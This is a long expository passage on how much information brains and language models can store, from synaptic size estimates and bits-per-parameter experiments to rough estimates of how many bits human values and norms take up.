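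A stricter threshold lowers the number only slightly. At 76 percent, Bartol and colleagues get 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits, and at 95 percent their formula gives about 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits. But 26 sizes carry less than 4.7 bits if an observer often mistakes one size for the next. If the sizes are spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale and the errors follow a bell curve, the mutual information between the intended size and the actual one is about 3.6 bits.

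The brain also needs time to set a synapse this precisely, because a synapse often fails to respond to an impulse. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that responds to one impulse in ten would have to average across 1,306 impulses, which takes about 22 minutes at one impulse a second. For the same reason, a single impulse can't convey a synapse's strength to the receiving cell. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* also notes that spine volume does not match synaptic strength perfectly. Some of the bits in a spine's size may therefore not affect the signal.

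### Other methods and other synapses

Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the CA1 block with a different method. They sorted 288 spine heads by size into bins so that no two heads in a bin differed by more than a typical pair does, which gave 24 bins. A spine's size would carry 4.59 bits if every bin held the same number of spines, but it carries 4.1 bits with the actual distribution.

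The older method depends heavily on the largest and smallest spines. Samavat and colleagues found that adding one unusually large spine from an earlier study would raise the older method's count to 39 sizes, but their own only from 24 to 25. They also put the variation within a typical pair at 12 percent, apparently because they used the standard correction for small samples. With that figure, the 2015 formula gives 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits, so the choice of method makes little difference in this tissue. However, the two teams overlap, and both analyses rely on very few pairs.

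Estimates for other parts of the brain are lower. *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses* (Bromer, Bartol and colleagues, 2018) estimated 6.5 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 2.7 bits per synapse, in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus in two rats. The estimate was 12.9 sizes, or 3.7 bits, on the side of the brain where the researchers had used electrical pulses to strengthen synapses half an hour earlier. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) used the binning method and got 2 bits without the pulses and 3 bits with them.

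The formula can give a positive number of bits even when there is no sign that activity determined the synapses' sizes. On the side that received no strengthening pulses, Bromer and colleagues found that sizes varied by 46 percent both within pairs of synapses that shared a history and within random pairs, so the shared history had apparently not made the synapses more alike. The 2.7 bits therefore describe how much spines vary in size, and may have little to do with what the rats had experienced.

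In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (2022), Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues found evidence for an even lower number in a mouse's visual cortex. They mapped 1,960 synapses between cells of one type, including 160 pairs in which both synapses joined the same two cells. The sizes fell into two overlapping groups, small and large. In about 82 percent of the pairs, both synapses belonged to the same group. Within a group, however, the size of one synapse did not help predict the other's.

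Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the size variation within each group is spontaneous, and in other researchers' experiments, spines kept changing size even when drugs blocked the cells' activity. If they are right, activity determines only whether a synapse is small or large, which is at most 1 bit. But the two groups disappeared when Dorkenwald's team included synapses from other kinds of cell. The team's paired synapses were also typically 46 thousandths of a millimetre apart, while Bartol's were within a few thousandths of each other. Local signals could make synapses that are close together match more closely in size.

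The table shows what each estimate would imply for a human brain with 100 trillion synapses.

| Synapses measured | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse | Total (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat CA1 (Bartol and colleagues) | 26 | 4.7 | 59 |
| Rat CA1 (Samavat and colleagues, 2024) | 24 | 4.1–4.6 | 51–57 |
| Rat dentate gyrus (Bromer and colleagues) | 6.5 | 2.7 | 34 |
| The same, after strengthening | 12.9 | 3.7 | 46 |
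| Mouse visual cortex (Dorkenwald and colleagues) | 2 groups | at most 1 | up to 12.5 |

### From one synapse to a whole brain

At 5 bits per synapse, Zheng and Meister's calculation comes to 62.5 terabytes, which they round to 50. The number of synapses is more uncertain than the number of bits in each. Merkle mentions counts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, which would put the total between 6 and 625 terabytes.

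This limit covers only the strengths of the connections. The brain also forms and removes synapses, so which cells are connected can carry information too. If a new synapse could attach to any of 1,000 nearby cells, the choice would add 10 bits per synapse and triple the total.

But most of the possible arrangements are useless. Zheng and Meister's total counts every combination of synaptic strengths as a working brain, even the one with every synapse at its maximum, which nobody could survive. Many other combinations would behave alike, because a cell responds to the combined effect of thousands of inputs. If two synapses join the same two cells, for example, swapping their strengths may make no difference.

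Synapses can also change without learning. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* reports that rodents replace up to 15 percent of their spines each day in the sensory cortex and 5 percent in the motor cortex. If a person replaced only 1 percent of her synapses a day, at 5 bits each, that would rewrite 5 trillion bits. At 10 bits a second, she takes in less than a million bits a day, so almost all of the rewriting would have to be chance or routine maintenance.

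Genes can't account for the difference either. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and each carries 2 bits. Zheng and Meister suppose, very generously, that every base controls a separate feature of the brain's wiring. Genes would then supply 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. Adding the 4 gigabytes they allow for a century of experience brings the total to less than 5 gigabytes. If a person's synapses held 60 terabytes of variation, more than 99.99 percent of it would have come from neither genes nor learning at that rate.

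### What a network can get back out

A brain would need direct access to a synapse's exact strength to use all of the synapse's bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a real network has to retrieve stored information through the firing of its cells. Reliable retrieval requires a lot of redundancy.

The Hopfield network, a standard mathematical model of memory, shows how large the loss can be. Suppose it has 1,000 cells, all connected to one another, and each memory is a pattern of cells that are on or off. To store a pattern, the network adds one unit to the strength of the connection between each pair of cells if they are in the same state, and subtracts one if they are in different states. If it later receives a damaged copy of the pattern, the cells push one another back towards the original.

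In 1985 the physicists Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated that such a network can store about 0.138 patterns per cell, or 138 patterns in 1,000 cells. Each connection's strength is then the sum of 138 steps up or down. These sums vary enough that each strength has an entropy of 4.6 bits, almost exactly Bartol and colleagues' figure for a real synapse. But at one bit per cell, the 138 patterns contain only 138,000 bits, and the network has about a million connections. That is 0.14 bits per connection, or 0.28 if we count each pair of cells once, since the connections in both directions have the same strength.

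Multiplying 4.6 bits by the number of connections gives far too high a total because the same 138 patterns determine every strength. Each connection contains some information about all of them, and most of it repeats what other connections contain. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) derives formulas for how much information single connections, pairs and larger groups carry about the stored data in a network of this general kind. Such formulas require a list of what the network has stored, so nobody can yet apply them to a person.

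In a network that David Willshaw and colleagues proposed in 1969, only a few cells are active at once, and a connection with two states can store up to 0.69 bits. The brain also has to keep old memories while it acquires new ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) explains that when synapses have a limited number of strengths, new memories automatically overwrite old ones. A synapse already at its maximum strength, for instance, can't record another increase.

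### Why capacity exceeds content

A synaptic capacity of 62.5 terabytes is about 16,000 times the upper limit of about 4 gigabytes set by how fast people take in information, and about 500,000 times Landauer's estimate of what people remember. Even if each synapse held only 1 bit, the capacity would be at least 1,000 times either figure.

Zheng and Meister suggest that so much spare capacity lets the brain store information inefficiently. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, so the brain can't rearrange its memories into the most compact form, whereas a computer can rearrange data to compress a file. The Hopfield network wastes storage for this kind of reason, but its inefficiency would explain only a factor of about 30. At 0.14 bits per synapse instead of 4.7, a brain could still hold 14,000 times Landauer's total.

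Zheng and Meister also mention massive redundancy as a possible explanation, but elsewhere in the same article they argue that the brain has few duplicate cells. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of her visual field, apparently because no spare cells can take over. This makes simple backup copies an unlikely explanation, though memory could still be redundant if many different cells each held part of the same memory, as the connections in a Hopfield network do.

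Landauer's idea that spare capacity makes retrieval more flexible could explain more of the gap. A person can remember a dinner when she smells garlic, passes the restaurant or hears the name of someone who was there. A brain that stored the memory separately under each cue would use more storage but could find it faster. Storing every memory under 100 cues would account for a factor of 100. Multiplied by the factor of 30 from the Hopfield network, that gives 3,000, which is still well short of 500,000.

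Much of the rest may be capacity that isn't available for memory. Merkle warned that the brain's many synapses may not all contribute to memory. Synapses also help people see, breathe and keep their balance, and many may have to stay at particular strengths to do so. Nobody has measured what share this is.

### Where lasting memory is held

All these totals assume that lasting memories are stored in synapses. *Interplay of hippocampal long-term potentiation and long-term depression in enabling memory representations*, a 2024 review, reports broad consensus that lasting changes in synaptic strength are the basis of long-term storage in the hippocampus. *Possible Role of Dopamine in the Enhancement of Intrahippocampal Arc Protein Expression*, from January 2026, starts from the same account but adds that early strengthening of a synapse is not enough to preserve a memory.

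Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, explains why preserving memories is difficult. The brain replaces most of its proteins within months, yet people remember events for decades. Francis Crick suggested that each active copy of a protein could switch on the new copies that arrive, so the setting would survive even after the cell had replaced every original molecule. Biologists know of several proteins that can work like this. But such a switch has only two settings, so a synapse would need several switches, or some other mechanism, to keep one of 26 sizes for life. Bartol and colleagues imaged the tissue at a single moment, so their images can't show how long a synapse keeps its size.

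Cook doubts that synapses hold lasting memories at all. He repeats several objections from Samuel Gershman, including that animals replace most of the spines in the hippocampus every two weeks. That turnover isn't decisive, because a memory spread over many synapses could survive if the brain replaced them gradually and the new ones took on suitable strengths. If synapses store memories, it is harder to explain why fruit fly larvae that learn from electric shocks to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis.

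Cook proposes instead that neurons store lasting memories in the cell nucleus, through the pattern of genes they keep active. Fibroblasts, which are cells found in skin and other tissues, maintain their type for decades in roughly this way. The difficulty is that the information would have to get from the synapses to the nucleus and later affect the cell's firing, within the second or so it takes to recall something. Cook speculates that active genes could affect firing by releasing a substance that binds calcium.

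If he is right, counting synapses doesn't give an upper limit on lasting memory. If each of 100 billion neurons could turn 20,000 genes on or off independently, together they could store 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 250 terabytes, four times the figure for synapses. That would be an overestimate, because most combinations of active genes wouldn't produce a working neuron. Landauer's estimate would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on where the brain stores memories.

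## What language models show about the storage that knowledge needs

Neuroscientists can estimate how much the brain's synapses could hold, but they can't list what a particular brain has stored, because a person comes to any experiment with years of unrecorded learning. Researchers can do both for a language model, an artificial neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It has a known number of parameters, which are numbers that change during training and act somewhat like the strengths of synapses. Researchers can choose every sentence in the training text, calculate how many bits the text contains, and test the network on all of it.

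### Ten million invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million invented people, giving each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Each university was one of 300, so recording a person's university takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The six facts take 47.6 bits per person, and the names add another 4 to 14 bits. The biographies also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no information because the employer determined it.

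A program turned the facts into English sentences, changing the wording each time. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much the network had learned about the facts, leaving out the wording, by checking the probability it gave to each correct answer. A network that gives the right university a probability of 1/300 has learned nothing about it, one that gives it a probability of ½ has learned 7.2 of the 8.2 bits, and one that is certain has learned all 8.2.

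When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters and for several designs. When each fact appeared only 100 times, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the parameters from 16 bits to 8 bits each. The networks lost almost no knowledge, so they needed at most 8 bits of storage for every 2 bits of fact. Rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The Hopfield network needs about 33 bits of connection strength for every bit it stores, so training can pack information much more tightly than Hopfield's simple rule does.

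The networks could also answer questions such as "What is Anya Forger's birthday?" But Allen-Zhu and Li cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on a single biography of each person, with fixed wording, could reproduce the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. Testing those networks on recitation would therefore have given a very different estimate of what they had stored than testing them with questions.

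### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 symbols, each picked at random from a set of 2,048, so that there were no patterns to learn. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If someone who has the trained network can describe a sequence in 200 bits, the network must contain the other 504. Morris and colleagues added up the bits contained in the network over all the sequences. The total rose as they added more sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

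Morris and colleagues say little about why their figure is higher than the 2 that Allen-Zhu and Li found. They describe the lower figure as an estimate from rounding, but Allen-Zhu and Li obtained it before they rounded anything.

Longer training probably explains some of the difference. One of Morris's networks, with 6.9 million parameters, could store about 36,000 sequences. Training on that many would have repeated each one 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-string test on a small network already trained on Wikipedia text. Its storage rose from 3.04 to 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained it for 16 times as long.

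But longer training doesn't seem to bring factual knowledge up to 3.6 bits per parameter. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained networks on random facts written as "Paris, capital of, France" rather than as English sentences, and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. With at least 1,560 facts, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues required every answer to be right, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memory. The stricter scoring probably lowers the figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks had near-perfect recall at up to 1.8 bits per parameter.

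A more likely reason is that facts are harder to look up. A network can identify a random string from its first few symbols, and the hundreds of bits that follow then count as stored. To answer a question about a fact, it has to pick out one combination of person and attribute, and the answer counts for only about 8 bits. Other tasks give still lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels.

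Basareh and colleagues also dispute that storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but they left most of the network out of their count. Their largest set had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and they counted only 4,617 parameters. That would be 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the part they left out, a table that gives each person, place or relation its own list of numbers. The table made up 99 percent of the network, and including it brings the figure back to about 2 bits per parameter.

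Smaller networks could store the facts when some followed from others, as they often do in human knowledge. In some of Basareh's sets, for instance, if Anna was Ben's sibling, then Ben was Anna's sibling.

### Landauer's billion bits in a network

At 2 bits per parameter, a network of about 500 million parameters could hold the billion bits that Landauer estimated for a lifetime's memory. The table shows how much that number of parameters depends on the experiment.

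| What the network stored | Bits per parameter | Parameters for a billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 500 million |
| Biographies, 100 appearances per fact (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 1 billion |
| Random facts (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.04–2.19 | 460–490 million |
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 280 million |
| Random strings, longest training (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 | 250 million |
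| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78–0.83 | 1.2–1.3 billion |

Even the largest of these networks would be small by current standards. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested openly available models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest could store 3,200 times Landauer's estimate for a human lifetime.

The conversion does not support Landauer's estimate, since any number of bits can be divided by two. It also assumes unusually good training conditions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much useless text and showed each useful fact 100 times, storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. At that rate, a network would need 20 billion parameters to store a billion bits. Marking the useful text with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two.

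People and language models also know different things. Li asked models about subjects as obscure as the research of little-known computer scientists, and the share of questions they answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. A person may know none of these answers but can recognise thousands of faces and ride a bicycle. The experiments with invented biographies provide no evidence about how many parameters those abilities need.

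Even within language models, the conversion works better for facts than for skills. Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear sign that newer ones recalled more facts than older ones of the same size. But newer models reason better for their size. Li says a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on some standard tests. So the number of parameters needed for a skill can fall substantially as training methods improve.

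Models can also perform equally well while storing different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues trained the same small set of additional parameters to add three-digit numbers, either by showing it the right answers or by rewarding it when its own answers were right. At the same accuracy, the version trained on the right answers had stored about three times as much information about the particular examples. This is a problem for any estimate of how much people have stored that is based on how well they perform, including Landauer's estimate from what adults can do.

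Brains may also need more hardware per bit than networks do. If a person's 100 trillion synapses hold a billion useful bits, that is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse, compared with about 2 bits per parameter. But people can remember a fact after hearing it once, while these networks needed hundreds of repetitions. Learning quickly may take more hardware, though none of these experiments tested that.

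### Compressing the meanings of words

Language models can also help check the estimate that a native language takes 12.5 million bits, nearly all of them for word meanings. Engineers often represent a word by a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. A program learns these numbers from the contexts where the word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. At 32 bits per number, each vector takes 9,600 bits.

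Tissier, Gravier and Habrard (2018), in *Near-lossless Binarization of Word Embeddings*, trained a network to compress each word's list of numbers into a short string of bits and rebuild the list from it. They penalised the network when different bits carried the same information. With 256 bits per word, GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, lost only 0.4 to 2.5 percent of its accuracy at sorting texts by topic or sentiment. The correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and people's ratings of how similar words are stayed at 0.37 on one test and fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on another.

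At 256 bits each, 40,000 words take 10.2 million bits, close to Mollica and Piantadosi's 12 million for meanings. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because Tissier and colleagues chose 256 bits to suit computer processors. The total would be 5 million bits at 128 bits per word and 20 million at 512. Both estimates also rest on the assumption that about 300 numbers are enough to represent a meaning.

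The 256 bits are useful only with a way to turn them back into a vector. The network does this with a table of about 77,000 numbers that all words share. At 32 bits per number, the table takes 2.5 million bits and raises the total to 12.7 million. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate leaves out shared knowledge of this kind, and the table gives a rough idea of how much it might add.

Compression made the vectors worse at completing analogies. To answer "Japan is to yen as India is to what?", a program subtracts the vector for "Japan" from the one for "yen", adds the one for "India", and looks for the nearest word. Compressing each GloVe vector to 256 bits reduced accuracy on such questions from 77 to 53 percent. Tissier and colleagues say the test is unsuitable because subtracting strings of bits makes little sense. But when they used the bits to rebuild ordinary vectors, which can be subtracted,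 accuracy was only 49 percent, so the 256 bits had lost some information about how words relate.

The original vectors were already missing a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the similarity of "dollar" and "buck" at 0.92, while the vectors gave 0.13. Xie and Alanwar argue that text contains the relations among words but not what the senses contribute to their meanings. A vector can place "turkey" near "goose", but it doesn't contain the taste of the meat or the sound of the bird. The total of 10.2 million bits therefore probably underestimates what people know about word meanings, though some of those bits may describe patterns in text that no speaker has learned.

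### Models that learn from a child's share of words

Most language models learn from far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) puts typical training sets at trillions of words. In the BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, entrants train models on much less. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 100 million words for one track, about what some people take in by age 20, and 10 million for another, about what some take in by age three.

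One of the competition's main tests gives a model pairs of sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the competition's leaderboard in early May 2026 was 80.75 percent. The paper's own model, which learned French from at most 100 million words, scored 85.97 percent on a similar test in Quebec French, though scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable.

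A good score suggests that the text contains enough information to learn the rule, but a bad score doesn't show that the information is missing. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores rose strongly with the amount of computation entrants used, under the same limits on text. Models trained with less computation presumably left some of the available information unused.

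Some of a model's success may also come from its design. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a model is trained on only a realistic amount of text, its built-in biases largely determine what it learns. Those biases then help the model learn, as innate knowledge might help a child, so a high score can't settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists.

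The training text isn't always much like what children hear, either. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 percent of the text in the first competition was the kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included Wikipedia articles. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, went further and had a large language model summarise and translate the training text. When they submitted their entry, it led the 2026 multilingual track and scored 11 points above their baseline. But the large model had presumably learned from far more text than the competition allows, and some of that knowledge may have carried over into its summaries and translations.

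We can learn little from the grammar scores about the 12 million bits for word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that syntax takes only about 700 bits, so the test covers one of the smallest parts of what a speaker knows. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists other tests in the 2026 competition, which cover knowledge of the world, keeping track of objects in a story, and whether models learn words in roughly the order children do. None of them measures how many bits a model has learned about a word. Children also learn meanings from what they see, but when the 2024 competition allowed pictures, entrants struggled to make good use of them.

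## How much of what people learn is values and norms

Nobody seems to have measured how many bits of values and norms a person learns. The closest published attempt is *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong that estimates the size of the books someone would need to look after people well. Any figure has to be a Fermi estimate, starting from vocabulary, lists of social rules or total memory. These estimates range from 15 kilobytes to about 4 gigabytes, mainly because the methods count different things.

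### What counts as a learned value

Researchers often leave the term "values" vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems act on human values. Most of the papers never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in.

An estimate in bits could reasonably cover everything a person has learned from other people about what is good, bad, required or forbidden. This includes norms, the shared rules about what people should or should not do. It excludes innate drives such as hunger, and plain facts such as the boiling point of water.

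Table manners fit this definition well. A child learns from her parents not to leave chopsticks standing in her food, a norm included in *NormViz* (2026), a collection covering 16 countries. A religious taboo on pork is just as short to state, but to follow it she also has to know the fact that gelatine often comes from pigs. Loyalty to a particular friend is harder to classify. Other people taught her that friends should stand by each other, but her attachment to this friend comes from the years they have spent together. Her taste in music may come partly from her older brother's records and partly from how her ears and brain respond to sound, and she probably can't tell how much comes from each.

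Innate drives may take few bits to specify. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes specify only fairly simple machinery, because they can't refer directly to concepts that a brain forms after birth. A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, another LessWrong post, mentions Steven Byrnes's suggestion that the brainstem's steering system amounts to thousands of lines of pseudocode. At 40 characters a line and 1 bit a character, 5,000 lines would be 200,000 bits. But simple drives can produce complicated values, as another comment there points out, because experience supplies the rest of the information. For example, a child who wants approval can learn many rules about how to get it.

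*The heritability of human values* criticises a related account of how people acquire values, using evidence from behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reports that twin studies of thousands of traits, from blood chemistry to personality, attribute about half of the variation to genes. This figure describes differences between people, so it doesn't mean that half of a person's values are innate. If everyone in a town has learned to queue, a twin study would find no variation in queuing there, even though each person had to learn it.

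### Words for good and bad

One way to estimate how much people learn about values and norms is to count the words they use to judge things, such as "rude", "fair" and "sacred". Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess was that the meanings of 40,000 words take 12 million bits, or 300 bits each. If 1 to 10 percent of those words are moral or evaluative, their meanings take 120,000 to 1.2 million bits, or 15 to 150 kilobytes.

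Both percentages are guesses. Researchers who study moral language often search for words from a fixed list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* applies this method to the speech of children and their caregivers, but warns that the method can miss some moral language. For example, people talking about care and harm also use words about family, emotions and health that aren't all in the dictionary.

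Many other words have an evaluative side. "Funeral" isn't a moral term, but most people who know the word also know not to laugh at one. We could instead suppose that a few of every word's dimensions of meaning describe how people judge the thing it names. With 3 such dimensions out of 300, the whole vocabulary would again contain 120,000 bits of evaluation, and with 30 it would contain 1.2 million.

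Counting words probably gives too low a total, because someone can know what "rude" means without knowing everything people consider rude. Three hundred bits may be enough to place the word close to "impolite" and far from "generous", but they don't include the rule against reading over a stranger's shoulder. Landauer's 1986 estimate for knowledge of words was much larger, at 500 million bits, and 1 to 10 percent of that would be 5 to 50 million bits.

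### Counting rules of thumb

Another approach is to list the norms themselves. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected 292,000 "rules of thumb", such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am."

The researchers began with 104,000 situations, each a single sentence or title. About 62,000 came from two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 came from short stories about everyday life, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Paid online workers read a situation and wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to contain an action and a judgment of it, and make sense without the original situation.

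The rules average ten words, so each takes about 50 bits at 5 bits per word. The whole collection comes to 14.6 million bits, or 1.8 megabytes. Removing exact duplicates leaves 260,000 rules, or 1.6 megabytes.

Many of the remaining rules overlap. For example, 451 rules contain a word beginning with "smok", including "It's bad to smoke" and "It's bad for your health to smoke cigarettes." If these 451 rules express only 20 separate ideas, and the rest of the collection is equally repetitive, there are about 13,000 distinct rules, which would take 650,000 bits, or 81 kilobytes. This estimate is probably too low, since most of the nine smoking rules that Forbes and colleagues print as a random sample make different points. One is that you may ask someone not to smoke in your car, though a person might work this out from the more general rule that owners decide what happens in their cars.

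How finely people divide their rules also affects the count. *Federating Governance* (2026) examines the rules of communities on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. One server may have a single rule requiring members to respect others' identities and their right to leave a conversation, while another splits this into two rules. As a check, the researchers removed one rule from each pair of overly similar rules on the same server.

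The number of items in a dataset can be even more misleading. *Whose Norms?* (2026) has 318,720 items, more than the number of rules in *Social Chemistry 101*. But it includes 48 versions of each scenario, which vary the ages and genders of the two people involved and how closely related their countries are. Dividing by 48 leaves 6,640 scenarios. The extra versions add information only where the right behaviour depends on those details, as when people address an older stranger more formally than a younger one.

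Newer collections of distinct norms are much smaller. *CRISP* (2026) combined three sources into 1,629 norms after removing duplicates, which would take 10 kilobytes at 50 bits each. *NormGenesis* (2025) defines 360 norms, 120 each for English, Korean and Chinese. These collections focus on cultural knowledge, so they leave out much of what almost everyone knows. For instance, *ScopeBench* (2026) asked people from 49 countries to describe acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that outsiders might not know about, so few would think to mention that it is wrong to push strangers down the stairs.

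*Social Chemistry 101* covers only English-speaking North America, and just 137 people worked on it, 89 percent of them white. More than half the situations are confessions or disputes, so the collection may miss norms that people rarely break or argue about, such as which way to face in a lift.

People also know how much a rule matters. The workers rated how good or bad each action was, how many people would agree, and how much social pressure they felt about it, each on a five-point scale. The three ratings add at most 7 bits, or 14 percent, to a rule.

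Surveys avoid some wording problems by combining a fixed list of behaviours with a fixed list of situations. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) uses Americans' ratings of 37 behaviours in 15 situations, or 555 combinations. A person can presumably judge far more. If she can judge 1,000 behaviours in 1,000 situations, and each judgment takes 2 bits, the total is 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes.

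She may not have to learn each combination separately. If every behaviour had a fixed level of acceptability and every situation a fixed level of strictness, she could work out all million judgments from 2,000 numbers, which would take 4,000 bits. But real norms also depend on how well the behaviour fits the situation. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) note in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that laughing is appropriate at a party but not at a funeral. Crying is more acceptable at the funeral. The figure for this grid should be somewhere between 4,000 and 2 million bits, depending on how well people generalise.

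### A share of a lifetime's memory

If 1 to 10 percent of Landauer's billion bits concern values and norms, the total is 10 to 100 million bits, or roughly 1 to 12 megabytes.

Evidence about how often people talk about morality gives some support for that range. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 50,961 snippets of speech from 542 Americans, collected by portable recorders that switched on at intervals during the day. It found moral content in 4.7 percent of the snippets and in 2.2 percent of 111,886 Facebook posts.

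People's own estimates were much higher. Participants in a separate study by Atari and colleagues thought that 21.5 percent of their conversations touched on morality. In earlier research by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, people answered repeated questions over several days and reported something moral or immoral in 28.9 percent of episodes. The recordings are probably a better guide to what people talk about, because asking people about morality may make them notice it more. Using 28.9 percent instead would raise the total to 36 megabytes.

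The share of conversation with moral content may still be a poor guide to how much of memory is values and norms. A parent may tell a child to say "thank you" a thousand times, but the child is learning only one norm. A snippet with moral content can also consist mostly of other information. Both points suggest that values take up less of memory than of talk. However, the recordings were of adults, who had already learned most of their society's norms, and children may hear far more instruction in them. People also learn norms by watching others, and some norms, such as many table manners, wouldn't count as moral content.

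Converting the bits into rules gives another check. Ten million bits would be 200,000 rules of 50 bits each, or about eight new rules a day for 70 years. A hundred million bits would be 78 a day. Even eight a day seems like a lot if people learn only general rules, but it is more plausible if they also remember particular cases, such as a cousin's wedding joke that nobody laughed at.

### If everything a person learns counts

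The highest estimates come from counting all learned information as part of a person's values, because almost any knowledge could affect what she wants or how she judges an action. This gives 125 megabytes using Landauer's estimate, and almost 4 gigabytes using Zheng and Meister's limit on what someone could take in over a century.

| What is counted | Low inputs | High inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
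| Meanings of evaluative words | 1% of 12 million bits | 10% of 12 million bits | 15–150 kilobytes |
| Rules of thumb | 13,000 rules at 50 bits | 292,000 rules at 50 bits | 81 kilobytes–1.8 megabytes |
| Share of lifetime memory | 1% of a billion bits | 10% of a billion bits | 1.25–12.5 megabytes |
| Everything learned | A billion bits remembered | 30 billion bits taken in | 125 megabytes–3.75 gigabytes |

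The result depends most on what counts as a value. The full collection of rules contains 14.6 million bits. Doubling the bits per rule doubles that total, and merging similar rules divides it by about 22. Counting everything the person remembers multiplies it by almost 70, and counting everything she could have taken in multiplies it by 2,000.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* gives an even higher range, from 100 megabytes to a terabyte, by estimating how much a caretaker would have to know. It suggests that a handful of good parenting books, or about 10 megabytes, can noticeably improve someone's parenting, so everything a parent knows about raising children might come to 100 megabytes. It gets a similar figure for zookeeping by assuming that 20 books of 1,000 pages would be enough to look after one species. The top of the range assumes 100 such books on each of 100 subjects, including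 medicine and sociology.

Much of that size comes from the way computers store text and pictures. At 500 words a page and 5 bits a word, the text of the 20 zookeeping books takes only 6 megabytes, and the text of all 10,000 books takes about 3 gigabytes. These books would also be full of facts. A zookeeper has to know which plants will poison a zebra, but that isn't part of what the zebra wants.

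A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* uses language models to set a different upper limit on how much information human values contain. He argues that a model with 8 billion parameters has a decent approximation of what people mean by "good" and fits in 8 gigabytes. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts, such a model could store about 2 gigabytes of knowledge. Nobody has worked out what fraction of this concerns values, but the model also has to store a great deal about geography, programming and other subjects.

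### Why a questionnaire needs only a hundred bits

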